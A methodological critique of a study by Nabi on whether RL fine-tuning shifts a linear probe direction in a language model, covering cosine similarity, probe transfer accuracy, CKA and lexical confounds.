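The base model's probe could still work on the RL model despite the cosine of 0.45 between the old and new directions, but Nabi doesn't report its accuracy there. If the two kinds of prompt were 10 standard deviations apart along the new direction, with equal spread in every direction, they would be 4.5 apart along the old one. The old probe would then classify about 99% of prompts correctly once its threshold was reset. If they were only 4 apart along the new direction, the old probe's accuracy would fall to about 82%, while a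 new probe would reach 98%.

It is also unclear how high the cosine would be if the direction hadn't moved. Two ways of estimating the direction within a single checkpoint agreed only to 0.85. Estimating it from two separate halves of the prompts would show how much of the apparent movement is noise. Measuring directions unrelated to the task would also show whether RL moved this distinction in particular or rotated the whole space. A pure rotation lowers the cosine but leaves CKA at 1, so Nabi's result doesn't necessarily conflict with the very high CKA scores in *PRISM*. However, it differs from the result in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, where RL with checked answers largely preserved concept directions.

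The direction that moved may not represent a concept of reasoning either. A classifier that used only word frequencies distinguished the two kinds of prompt 96% of the time, so the direction may reflect little more than mathematical vocabulary. Nabi also measured activations only at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. If RL changed how the model begins its answers, activations there could shift considerably while the model's concepts stayed the same. Nabi saved the activations from both versions, so the old probes could be run on the RL model without further training of the language model.
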